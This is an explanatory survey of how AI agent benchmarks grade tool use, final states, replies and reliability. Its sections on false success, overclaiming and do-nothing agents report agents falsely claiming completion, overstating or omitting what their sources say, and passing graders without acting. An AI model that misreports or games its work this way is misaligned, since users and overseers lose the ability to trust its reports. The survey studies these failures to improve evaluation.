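A check at the end of a run doesn't show how far a failed run got, so *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, also grades the steps in between. Its agents use 34 tools for things like contacts, messages, reminders and phone settings, and a language model plays the user.

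Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The agent must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, and then send the message. The last milestone is that the right message is in the database. The grader scores each milestone from 0 to 1 by how closely the run matches it, then averages the scores. Scenarios can also have minefields, which are events that must not happen. If the agent triggers one, its score for the whole scenario is zero.

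For the meeting with Ann, the milestones might be that the assistant finds the meeting, that a meeting with her appears on Friday at 2 p.m., and that the Wednesday one is gone. All three runs reach all three milestones, including the run that deletes the budget review. To catch that run, the test's author has to add a minefield that is triggered if any other meeting is lost. ToolSandbox can also check that a database didn't change between two milestones, which catches unwanted changes to it during that part of the run.

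Milestones have to describe results, or they will have the same problem as call matching. For example, the milestone "The assistant calls the update tool" would fail an assistant that reached the same result another way. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing good milestones takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision.

The methods grade the three runs as follows:

| Grader | Direct | Other route | Extra deletion |
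|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of calls | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Expected calls appear somewhere | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Goal only | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Exact match of final state | Pass | Fail if ID numbers count | Fail |
| Required and allowed changes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Milestones alone | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Milestones with a minefield | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Partial credit is useful to a developer but easy to misread. If the assistant creates the Friday meeting but doesn't remove the Wednesday one, it reaches two of the three milestones and scores 67 out of 100, but the user now has two meetings with Ann. GPT-4o, the best model in Lu and colleagues' 2024 results, scored 73.0, which doesn't mean it finished 73% of the tasks.

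### The agent that does nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes orders or bookings. To pass, the agent must leave the database identical to the goal database, and its replies must contain certain required details, such as a refund amount.

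The main benchmarks that grade actions by their results compare like this:

| Benchmark | Setting | Tasks | What the grader checks | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBench (2024) | Simulated office | 690 | Final state of five databases | 43% (GPT-4) |
| τ-bench (2024) | Simulated shop and airline | 115 and 50 | Final database and details in the reply | 61.2% and 35.2% (GPT-4o) |
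| ToolSandbox (2024) | Simulated phone tools | 1,032 | Milestones and minefields | 73.0 out of 100 (GPT-4o) |
| STAGE-Claw (June 2026) | Real calendar, email and other apps | 40 | Final state of the apps, with partial credit | 77.1 out of 100 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| CRM-Agent-Bench (December 2026) | Simulated business systems | 555 | Calls, reply and state, all at once | 83.6% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

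τ-bench deliberately includes some impossible requests. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that the policy says can't be changed, and the agent should refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so R is empty in the formula, and an agent that changes nothing meets the condition.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that this lets an agent pass without doing any work. An agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, which is more than GPT-4o passes, and 6% of the retail ones.

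The same weakness affects the other benchmarks. About 18% of WorkBench's tasks require no change, such as cancelling the meetings on a day that has none. An agent that never changed the databases should pass all of these, and so score well above Llama 2, the weakest model in the 2024 results, which scored 3%. In ToolSandbox, some scenarios lack a tool that the agent needs, and the agent should recognise this. Mistral 7B, a small model that averaged 29.8 overall, scored 76.8 on these scenarios, while GPT-4o scored 42.0. Lu and colleagues explain that weak models do well here because they rarely manage to call tools.

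A careful refusal and a blank reply leave the database in the same state, so even a better comparison of states can't distinguish them. The grader could instead require the agent to look up the booking before refusing, or assess its explanation, perhaps with an LLM judge. The tester can also publish a do-nothing agent's score alongside those of real agents, and report results for possible and impossible requests separately. Both take little work, and readers would see that 35% on the airline tasks was not an impressive score.

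τ-bench's check of the replies has a loophole too. It looks for the required details anywhere in the text, so on a few tasks an agent can pass by sending the customer the entire database. The state check, for its part, can miss a broken rule. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might return an item without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

### When the answer key is wrong

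Graders can also fail an agent that did everything right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, and some tasks referred to dates that had already passed. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, accuracy rose significantly across the 15 models they tested.

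WorkBench had similar faults. In one task, the user asked to push back the first meeting of the day by two hours, but under the instructions no meeting could end after 6 p.m. The answer key had the meeting ending at 6:30, so a model that correctly refused the request failed the task. For ten email tasks, the key handled line breaks differently from how the prompt displayed them, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten. When Styles and Miller rescored GPT-4 after fixing these and other problems, its score rose from 49% to 57%. The model was no better, so about eight points of the difference between a 2024 score and a 2026 one could come from the corrections alone.

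τ-bench has had corrections as well. Sierra, the company behind it, has added fixes from the community to the original airline and retail tasks. systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates the corrected sets to March 2026, as part of a larger release called τ³-bench, and adds that the developers now mark the original version as outdated. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older domains. Since both the models and the tasks have changed, the rise from GPT-4o's scores doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

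Correcting the keys doesn't stop a do-nothing agent from passing. For an impossible request, the correct key is still "no change".

### Once in several attempts, or every time

Language models vary from run to run, so an assistant that moves Ann's meeting correctly today may get it wrong next week. Two measures summarise repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. If a tester runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed, the estimates for that task are:

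pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose the assistant moves Ann's meeting correctly in three runs out of four, and k is 2. The four runs form six pairs. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Only three pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 50%.

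The two measures can favour different assistants. Imagine that one assistant always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has an even chance of success at every task:

| Assistant | Average success | Pass@4 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds at half its tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance at every task | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Pass@4 makes the second assistant look far better, and for some work it is. A programmer with good automatic tests can generate four versions of a program and keep the one that passes. Someone moving a meeting can't do this, because the first attempt already changes the real calendar. The user can learn which requests to hand to the first assistant, but has to check the second assistant's work on every request, which takes about as long as moving the meeting by hand.

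For a request made only once, the average success rate gives the chance that it will work. Pass^k matters more for requests that come up every week, and for deciding whether to stop checking the results.

In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, pass^8 would have been much lower, about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

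The gap is smaller for the best recent system in CRM-Agent-Bench. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% over three rounds and succeeded all three times on 78.2% of tasks. If it had the same 85.5% chance on every task, it would succeed all three times on about 63% of them. The gap is still wide on harder tasks. Sierra reports that in March 2026, on a newer set of tasks that require searching a company's documents, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% on the first try and had a pass^4 of 9.3%.

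Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' randomness turned down as far as the settings allowed, and still found that agents often failed at tasks they could solve. They measure consistency separately from accuracy. If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when half succeed. On the corrected airline tasks, Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65, and another with 32.1% accuracy and a consistency of 0.69. The second agent is slightly more consistent, but mostly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

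Repeating a test won't expose a grader that rewards inaction. The do-nothing agent has a perfect consistency of 1, and its pass^k on the original airline tasks is 38% for every k.

Pass^k also counts every failure equally, whether the assistant left the calendar alone or deleted the budget review. A user needs to know how often the assistant makes unwanted changes like that deletion. Claude Fable 5 caused side effects on 1.9% of WorkBench's tasks. If each of a user's requests carried the same risk, the chance of at least one unwanted change in 50 requests would be 1 − 0.981⁵⁰, or about 62%.

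## How is the reply graded when many answers would do?

Comparing calendars can show whether Ann's meeting moved to Friday, but not what the assistant told the user. Suppose the assistant left the meeting on Wednesday but said it had moved. A state check would fail the run because the meeting didn't move, but it wouldn't grade the reply. The false reply is probably worse for the user than the missed change, because it leaves them no reason to look at the calendar before Friday.

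Many requests also leave no final state to compare with an expected one. Someone who asks for a studio apartment to rent wants a recommendation, and several studios might be suitable. The grader has only the reply and any attached files, and must check whether the assistant left out something the user asked for or gave a rent that no listing supports.

### "Done", when it isn't

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often agents produce false successes, which it defines as claims of completion that the stored state contradicts. One of its tests uses AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps and a program checks the databases afterwards. The agents also record in a status field whether they have finished, so the researchers didn't have to interpret the wording of a reply. Among the agent designs that give an explicit signal of completion, 75.8% of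 failures were false successes.

That rate is a share of failed runs only. If an assistant finished 80% of its requests and falsely reported success in the same share of its failures, about 15 of every 100 requests would end in a false report. About one in six of its "done" messages would be wrong, and the user would have no easy way to tell which.

Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, because agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent read data, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. LLM judges, language models that grade another system's output, often missed these false successes because they took a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

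A much simpler detector, which uses the sequence of API calls, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks it hadn't seen before. This means that, given one false success and one run that isn't one, it ranks the false success as more suspicious 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On τ²-Bench, a detector that used only the text of the agent's closing message reached 0.83. Both detectors learned the habits of particular agents on particular tests, so a developer would need to check them again on a new assistant.

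*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent's report with the agent's own tool records, without pressuring the agent to lie. A false claim in the report differs from an ordinary made-up fact because the evidence against it is already in the text the model is working from. The paper also quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

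A reply that matches the assistant's records but is false is a particular risk when the assistant is made of several agents. If a calendar agent wrongly reports that it moved a meeting, the orchestrator records a success and passes the error on to the user. To catch the error, a grader has to check the calendar itself or the calendar agent's own calls.

### A fixed standard instead of a fixed answer

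*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 requests that have many acceptable answers. One user wants a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. If the answer key named one bag, an agent that found a better one would fail, and the key could go out of date when the price changed.

Huang and colleagues therefore set the grading criteria before any agent starts, without requiring one particular answer. Each request has 7.6 criteria on average, which at least three people agree on. They then test the criteria on good and bad sample outputs, and revise them until valid alternatives pass and known mistakes lose marks.

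Some criteria cover needs that the user doesn't mention. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would reasonably expect advice on preparing for the cold. A good human assistant would think of this, but including such criteria makes the grade depend partly on what the benchmark's writers consider reasonable.

The agents work on the live web and choose their own sources. Each agent first gets the user's request, then a form for entering the facts the grader will check. The finished work might be a comparison table, a travel plan or a small tool.

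### Checking a studio recommendation

In one task, the agent searches public listings and recommends one to three studios. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the user can pay $1,500 a month and the agent recommends a studio with $1,450 rent and $80 in monthly fees, but gives the total as $1,480.

An ordinary program checks the arithmetic. It adds the rent and fees, gets $1,530, and reports that the submitted total is wrong and that the studio is over the limit. Programs also check whether parts of the submission agree with each other and whether each file has the required structure.

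The program can't check whether the rent is really $1,450, so the grader retrieves the page the agent cited, and a language model compares it with the claim. The studio task requires the exact listing on a page the property controls, so a general search page doesn't count. If the listing gives $1,495, the claim fails. If the page doesn't load, the claim counts as unverified, not as false.

This comparison tests whether a source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. If a landlord let the studio and forgot to update the listing, the page would still support the wrong availability date.

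Grading the quality of the recommendation takes more judgement. One studio might be cheaper and another available sooner, and the user needs to understand that choice. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, grades this part. It receives the agent's work, the results of the earlier checks and a rubric, a written list of criteria. The rubric divides the work into components, 4.3 per task on average, and the judge scores each from 1 to 5.

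Descriptions called anchors explain what earns a 1, a 3 or a 5. For the quality of the studio recommendation, they might read like this:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Lists studios without giving a reason to choose any of them |
| 3 | Recommends one and gives a reason, but ignores its drawbacks |
| 5 | Compares the studios on cost and move-in date, and explains what the user gives up with each |

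Scores of 2 and 4 are for work that falls between two anchors. Without the anchors, one judge's 3 could easily be another's 4.

### What counts as a pass

Let s₁ to sₙ be the component scores and w₁ to wₙ their weights, which add up to 1. The overall score is:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / 5

A task passes if S is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. With four equally weighted components, the rule works like this:

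| Component scores | Overall score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 4, 3 | 85% | Pass |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 85% | Fail, because one component is below 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | Fail |

The 85% threshold is demanding. Work fails even if it earns a 4 on everything, although many users would be happy with it. The minimum of 3 makes little difference. When Huang and colleagues removed it, only five more of the 1,463 runs passed.

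A failed check doesn't automatically fail the task. The judge considers the check results when it scores the components, so the $1,530 studio could still pass if the error lowered one component to 3 and the others scored 5, 5 and 4. Huang and colleagues reason that an isolated problem, such as a page that won't load, may matter little to the whole task. That makes sense for a missing page but is harder to defend for a price limit the user set. A stricter grader could fail any recommendation that a program finds to be over budget.

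### Where good agents lose points

Huang and colleagues tested 23 configurations, each a combination of a model, a harness and a setting for how much reasoning the model does. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the best pass rate, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). Of all 1,771 runs, 32.30% passed.

With 77 tasks, the standard error of the top score is almost 6 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra passed only four fewer tasks than the leaders, so the order at the top could be due to chance. The scores also leave out some failures that a user would notice, because Huang and colleagues reran any attempt that timed out or crashed until they had a clean run.

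The pass rates depend heavily on the 85% threshold. At 75%, Opus 5.5 would pass 85.71% of tasks, and at 95% it would pass 11.69%. The ranking changes much less, and one of the two leading Claude models comes first at every threshold Huang and colleagues tried. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing assistants than for estimating how often a user would be satisfied.

To see what went wrong, Huang and colleagues counted every component that scored below 5. They compared four high-scoring configurations with six that cost less than 15 cents per task. These are some of the faults they found, with the number per 100 components:

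| Fault | Example | High-scoring | Low-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't look into an unstated need | Assessed the market for a short-term rental cabin near Asheville without checking whether local rules allow such rentals | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Looked into it but didn't report it properly | Gave wages for software developers without the warning that the figures include software testers | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| Claimed more than the cited page | Suggested rewarding newsletter referrals with store credit, citing a page that mentioned only a shoutout | 9.1 | 5.4 |
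| Contradicted the cited page | Put a 2027 conference in Nashville while citing a page that gave Seattle | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Didn't meet the stated conditions | Compared five offers for a sneaker, all from the same retailer | 4.1 | 5.2 |

Replies from the better configurations overstated their sources more often than replies from the cheap ones. These errors were usually small and lowered the score by one point. They are also hard for a user to spot, because the link leads to a relevant page that supports most of the claim.

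The missing warning about wages is a different kind of failure, because GPT-6.1 Sol had found during its research that the figures included testers but left this out of the table and summary. More searching wouldn't have helped the user. In the high-scoring group, faults like this were slightly more common than failures to look into a need at all.

The cheap configurations also failed to deliver a valid output file in 7.1% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the high-scoring group. A run without a valid file scores zero, however good the research was.

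### Can a language model judge this?

The grades are only useful if the judge is reliable, so Huang and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two people. They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement that Cemri and colleagues used for failure labels, because a judge who gives a 4 where a person gives a 5 is closer than one who gives a 1. It can be written as:

κ = 1 − (average observed distance) / (average distance expected by chance)

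The distance is the number of steps between two scores. For example, if two people's scores differ by 0.5 points on average, and would differ by 1.4 points by chance alone, kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.4, or about 0.64.

| What they judged | Sample | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a page supports a claim | 90 claims | 0.709 | 0.810 |
| Rubric score for a component | 72 components | 0.628 | 0.642 |

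On sources, the model is useful but noticeably worse than a second person would be. On rubric scores, it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This is a modest standard, because the two people often disagreed even with the same anchors. In a second check, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the people's agreement with each other was only 0.570, so a gap of 0.014 between judge and people is too small to mean much.

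A disagreement of one point can also decide whether a task passes. If the judge scores four equal components 5, 5, 4 and 3, the task passes with 85%. If a person gives the first component a 4 instead, the task fails with 80%. Huang and colleagues measured agreement on components, so their figures don't show how often people would agree with the final verdict. The people who scored components also received the same check results as the judge, so an error in those results could have misled both the people and the judge in the same way.

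The judge's average scores were consistent, staying between 85.52% and 86.26% when it graded the same 77 outputs five times. Consistent scores can still be wrong, so Huang and colleagues also planted 472 faults in the agents' work, for example by changing a price or replacing a citation with another page from the same site. The full grader caught 90.7% of them. A judge with the rubric but no results from the other checks caught 83.1%, and one that gave the whole output a single score from 1 to 5 caught 80.7%.

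The advantage is clearest for altered values, such as prices, because a wrong price looks as plausible as a right one until someone checks the page. The full grader caught 85.8% of the altered values, and the judge with only the rubric caught 67.5%.

The full grader also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims, or 11.7%. These false alarms matter more when most claims are sound. If 10 of every 100 claims were false, the grader would, at these rates, flag about 9 of the false ones and 10 or 11 of the true ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. This is a good reason not to fail a task over one doubtful citation. Huang and colleagues didn't report how often the simpler judges flagged unaltered claims, so it's hard to say how much of the full grader's advantage comes from flagging more claims in general.

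Evidence from the checks lowers the grades substantially. On 50 saved outputs, the judge with only the rubric gave an average of 66.7%, while the full grader gave 50.1%. A developer who relies on a model's impression of a finished report will probably overestimate the assistant.

### The same answers, a month later

A studio that was available on Monday may be gone by Friday, so the same answer can score lower if it is graded later. Huang and colleagues saved one set of outputs for all 77 tasks and graded it three times. The average score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days.

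The grader compares each claim with the page as it is on the day of grading, so an unchanged answer can score lower over time. This would be a defect in most tests, but it is intended here because a recommendation based on an old price or a past vacancy is less useful to someone acting on it now. When Huang and colleagues ran three agents again after 30 days and graded the new work promptly, scores showed no general decline and the agents kept the same order. The old answers therefore scored lower because they were out of date, not because the test had become harder.

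Testers therefore have to grade competing assistants at about the same time. If one assistant's work were graded a month later, it could lose more than seven points for reasons unrelated to its quality. Saving a copy of each cited page when the agent submits its work would let testers distinguish claims that were wrong from the start from those that later became outdated.

### Does LifeVal test action or advice?

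OpenAI announced *LifeVal*, a benchmark with a similar purpose, on 2 November 2026. It measures how much AI helps people with everyday errands, such as arranging childcare, managing money and dealing with official forms. The published details suggest that this help includes both giving good advice and doing the work.

OpenAI says in its announcement that LifeVal's tasks require action beyond advice or conversation, according to 박정환 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. Examples include an application for food assistance in Texas and tickets for a show in Ann Arbor. Another task, reviewing someone's answers to a law school admission test, is closer to advice.

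凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report on OpenAI's accompanying paper, describes the grading in more detail. The agents browse websites, fill in forms and produce files, and can draw on the user's past conversations. One AI grader checks whether the agent actually took an action, such as buying a ticket, or only claimed to. A second looks for shortcuts and gives a score of zero if it finds one.

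If that account is right, LifeVal tests whether an agent acts and guards against false reports of completion. But several examples in the same report end with a summary of medical records, three candidates for a nanny, or a suitable flight. An agent can complete these tasks without booking or changing anything. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can research and prepare everyday tasks, but weaker evidence that it can safely complete a purchase.

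At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 scored 49.3% and GPT-6 Astra 80.6%. Most of that gain came in one step, when GPT-5.4 reached 73.0%. These figures are average rewards across repeated attempts at 169 tasks, as 박정환 points out, so they don't mean that GPT-6 Astra finished 80.6% of the tasks. (凤凰网 gives the number of tasks as 148.)

A model can have a high average score and still fail most tasks. On a sample of 25 EverydayBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 78.4% but passed only 32%. LifeVal's scores may be distributed differently, but outsiders can't check. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, notes that OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks, the grading code or the margins of error.

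## What does a single complete command leave untested?

Most of the requests so far give the assistant everything it needs in one message. Auto-SLURP's assistant can't ask questions, and WorkBench words each task so that only one outcome is right. Real requests are often less complete. "Move my meeting with Ann to Friday" sounds clear, but several things outside the sentence could still decide whether the assistant succeeds:

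| What the command leaves out | How it could affect the meeting with Ann |
|---|---|
| Permission | The assistant can read the calendar but not edit it |
| A hidden setting | The work calendar isn't connected, so a search for Ann finds nothing |
| An action only the user can take | The calendar service wants the user to approve a sign-in on their phone |
| A missing requirement | Ann is travelling on Friday, so the meeting needs a video link |
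| A fact from an earlier session | The user said last month that they keep Friday afternoons free |

A test made of complete commands can't measure whether an assistant asks, explains or remembers when it should. The calendar could also change while the assistant works, which the Gaia2 benchmark tests.

### When the user has to act too

In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gives the customer a phone to operate. When a customer complains that mobile data isn't working, the agent can look up the account and enable roaming, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The paper calls this dual control, because both the agent and the customer can change the state.

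The state consists of the company's database, the condition of the customer's phone, and the history of messages and actions. The agent has 13 tools for the database, and the customer has 30 for the phone. Only one of them acts at a time, and each sees only the results of its own tools and the other's messages. The agent therefore can't check directly whether airplane mode is off. It has to tell the customer where to look, wait for an answer, and interpret it.

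A program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it (for example, by turning on airplane mode), the actions that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, from which Barres and colleagues chose 114. The program confirms that each task stays unsolved until the last repair and that the full set of repairs solves it. This should prevent some of the answer-key errors that affected WorkBench and the original τ-bench. The grader checks only the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

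GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, solved 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the new telecom tasks. To find out why, Barres and colleagues also let the agent operate the phone itself. GPT-4.1 then did 18 percentage points better and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, 25 points better. Guiding a simulated user was therefore a large part of the difficulty. The comparison probably overstates this somewhat, because the agent working alone also received a written summary of the problem and of what would count as success.

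Long repairs were hard in both set-ups. With a customer involved, success fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Agents also did better when the customer was a patient office administrator who knew her phone than when she was a retired librarian who used hers mainly for calls and texts. A customer with no described character was about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder.

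The best models have since learned to complete nearly all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. The tasks now barely distinguish the strongest models, but a phone menu with a known set of faults is still much simpler than a person's whole digital life.

### Settings the assistant has to discover

Chen and colleagues extend dual control to a personal assistant in *PAUSE*, which they presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. The assistant works on a simulated health platform that combines fitness trackers, meal records, medical appointments and a shop. The state at any moment is

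s = (D, I, C)

where D is the user's data, such as meals and workouts, I is the profile and account information, and C is the configuration: permissions, subscriptions, the wallet and access to outside services. Neither the user nor the assistant can see all of it.

Of the assistant's 50 tools, 29 cover the platform's own records and reminders, nine cover shopping, six cover medical services and six cover connected devices. The assistant can change a meal record or book an appointment, but it can't change critical settings. The user has seven tools for those, including ones to connect a tracker, allow purchases, share private notes and add money to the wallet.

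Some of the assistant's tools stay locked until the user acts. For example, the assistant can't read a tracker's raw data until the user connects the device and grants permission. It can check which features are available, and a locked feature returns a restricted status.

In harder cases, there is no such warning. If a search for recent runs returns an empty list, the user may not have run, or the watch that records their runs may not be connected. An assistant that doesn't check which could tell a keen runner that they haven't exercised for two weeks.

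Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model from Google, failed in a similar way. The user wanted to compare morning and evening runs from the past two weeks, move a medical appointment and save a note about both. The assistant searched for runs and found none. It then checked the settings, which listed a Fitbit as connected and a Xiaomi account as disconnected. It asked about the Fitbit instead of asking the user to connect the Xiaomi account, got another empty list and eventually used Fitbit runs that were more than two weeks old. It did move the appointment and save the note, so the user would have had good reason to think everything had gone well.

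### Two ways of grading PAUSE

PAUSE has 180 tasks in three groups. The 63 easy data tasks mostly involve looking things up. The 57 hard ones add steps such as booking an appointment or upgrading a subscription, often with a permission or connection missing at the start. In the other 60, the assistant has to buy the best product within limits on price, size and nutrition.

Chen and colleagues grade the shopping tasks by checking the final state for the right product, quantity and size, the best voucher and a total within budget. The data tasks have no single correct answer, so an LLM judge compares each run with a list of targets, such as "identify the usual workout time" and "book an appointment outside it". A run's target score is the fraction of targets it meets. They also report a stricter completion rate, which appears to require every target.

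As a second check on the data tasks, a program measures how much the assistant's tool calls overlap with those in a reference run. It uses F1, as in slot scoring, but counts matching calls instead of matching slots.

| Model | Easy data tasks completed | Hard data tasks completed | Shopping score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.7% | 59.1% | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.1% | 48.4% | 72.1 |
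| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 47.3% | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92.1% | 43.8% | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 69.9% | 35.1% | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 19.3% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.3% | 17.6% | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.6% | 14.1% | 41.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 28.6% | 10.5% | 18.3 |

GPT-5 completed almost every easy task but fewer than half of the hard ones. Chen and colleagues report that no model reached 70% on tasks that require reasoning about state and awareness of settings. That is true of the hard data tasks, where the best result was 59.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly above 70 on shopping, but that score includes partial credit. The model bought the right product in 90% of tasks and the right quantity and size in 60%, and it stayed within budget in 58%.

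On the hard data tasks, too, partial credit hides many failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 57.8% of the targets but completed only 19.3% of the tasks. In one run, it found three lunches that broke the user's dietary rules and replaced them correctly. It then mistook the calories the user had burned for calories eaten, so its comparison with the user's daily goal was wrong.

The models failed for different reasons. On the hard tasks, most of Gemini 3 Flash's errors came from misunderstanding the settings. DeepSeek-V3.2 often lost track of dates in long conversations, even with reasoning turned on, and then searched the wrong period. GPT-4.1 frequently miscalculated or looked in the wrong place.

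Some of the trouble with settings arose because the models lacked information about how the platform worked. Chen and colleagues gave three of the models written guidance on what the permissions meant and what to do when one was missing. Errors involving settings fell for all three, most clearly for Gemini 3 Flash and only slightly for GPT-4.1. A company that builds an assistant for its own platform can put the same guidance in the harness, so the scores without it probably understate how well a finished product would do.

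I would not put much weight on Gemini 3 Flash's lead on the hard tasks. The lead is about six tasks out of 57, which could be luck, and the same model also simulated the user and judged the results. Its verdicts on hard tasks matched human ones 84.7% of the time. The overlap scores don't fully settle the matter, because Gemini 3 Flash also produced some of the reference runs, along with GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. I trust the gap between easy and hard tasks much more, since it appears for every model and is usually large.

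### What the user hasn't said

PAUSE's users know what they want and say so, whereas *π-Bench* (2026) tests how assistants handle users who leave things out. It has 100 tasks for five simulated people: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each person works with the assistant over 20 sessions that share files, and some later tasks depend on decisions made in earlier ones.

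Every task starts with a short request and has a list of hidden intents, which are requirements the user hasn't mentioned. (These differ from the intents in SLURP, which name a kind of action.) After each reply from the assistant, the simulated user goes through the remaining hidden intents and labels them as follows:

- Completed: the assistant has already met the requirement without being told.
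- Inferred: the assistant has asked a question aimed at that requirement, and the user answers it.
- Provided: the assistant has done neither, so the user volunteers the information.

The label "inferred" is slightly misleading, since the assistant gets it by asking. A vague question such as "anything else?" doesn't count. The session ends once every hidden intent has a label and the assistant has given its final response.

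Proactivity is the share of hidden intents that the user didn't have to volunteer:

Proactivity = (completed + inferred) / all hidden intents

Completeness is the share of items on a separate checklist that the finished work satisfies:

Completeness = checklist items satisfied / all checklist items

One of the researcher's tasks shows why the two can diverge. The user asks for a week's meal plan at 20 to 30 yuan, but also wants a table, nutrient figures for each meal, portions that suit their body, and backup meals. Suppose the checklist has five items: all seven days, the price limit, the table, correct nutrient figures and the backups. Two imaginary assistants might do this:

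| | Waits to be told | Anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intents completed | 0 | 2 (remembers the table and the user's build) |
| Hidden intents inferred | 0 | 1 (asks about backup meals) |
| Hidden intents provided | 4 | 1 (nutrient figures) |
| Proactivity | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Mistakes in the final plan | None | Two dinners over the limit, wrong nutrient figures |
| Completeness | 5/5 = 100% | 3/5 = 60% |

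The first assistant produces the better plan, but the user has to correct it four times. The second saves the user most of that work but gets the details wrong. In a real run, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sensibly asked how to send a booking email and drafted much of the right message. It earned credit for proactivity but scored low on completeness because there was no evidence that it had sent the email.

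In spring 2026, the team behind the benchmark tested nine models, all in the same harness. The table gives five of them, with averages over three runs:

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Hidden intents settled by asking | Hidden intents the user had to volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 12.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 10.5% | 26.4% |
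| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 11.3% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 9.9% | 45.9% |

(The last two columns pool all hidden intents, while the proactivity score averages over tasks, so the figures don't add up exactly.)

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to rank, because their scores varied by one or two points between runs. Kimi finished nearly as much of the work as the leaders but left far more for the user to spell out. All nine models settled only 8% to 12% of hidden intents by asking useful questions. They mostly either acted on a requirement unprompted or waited for the user to mention it.

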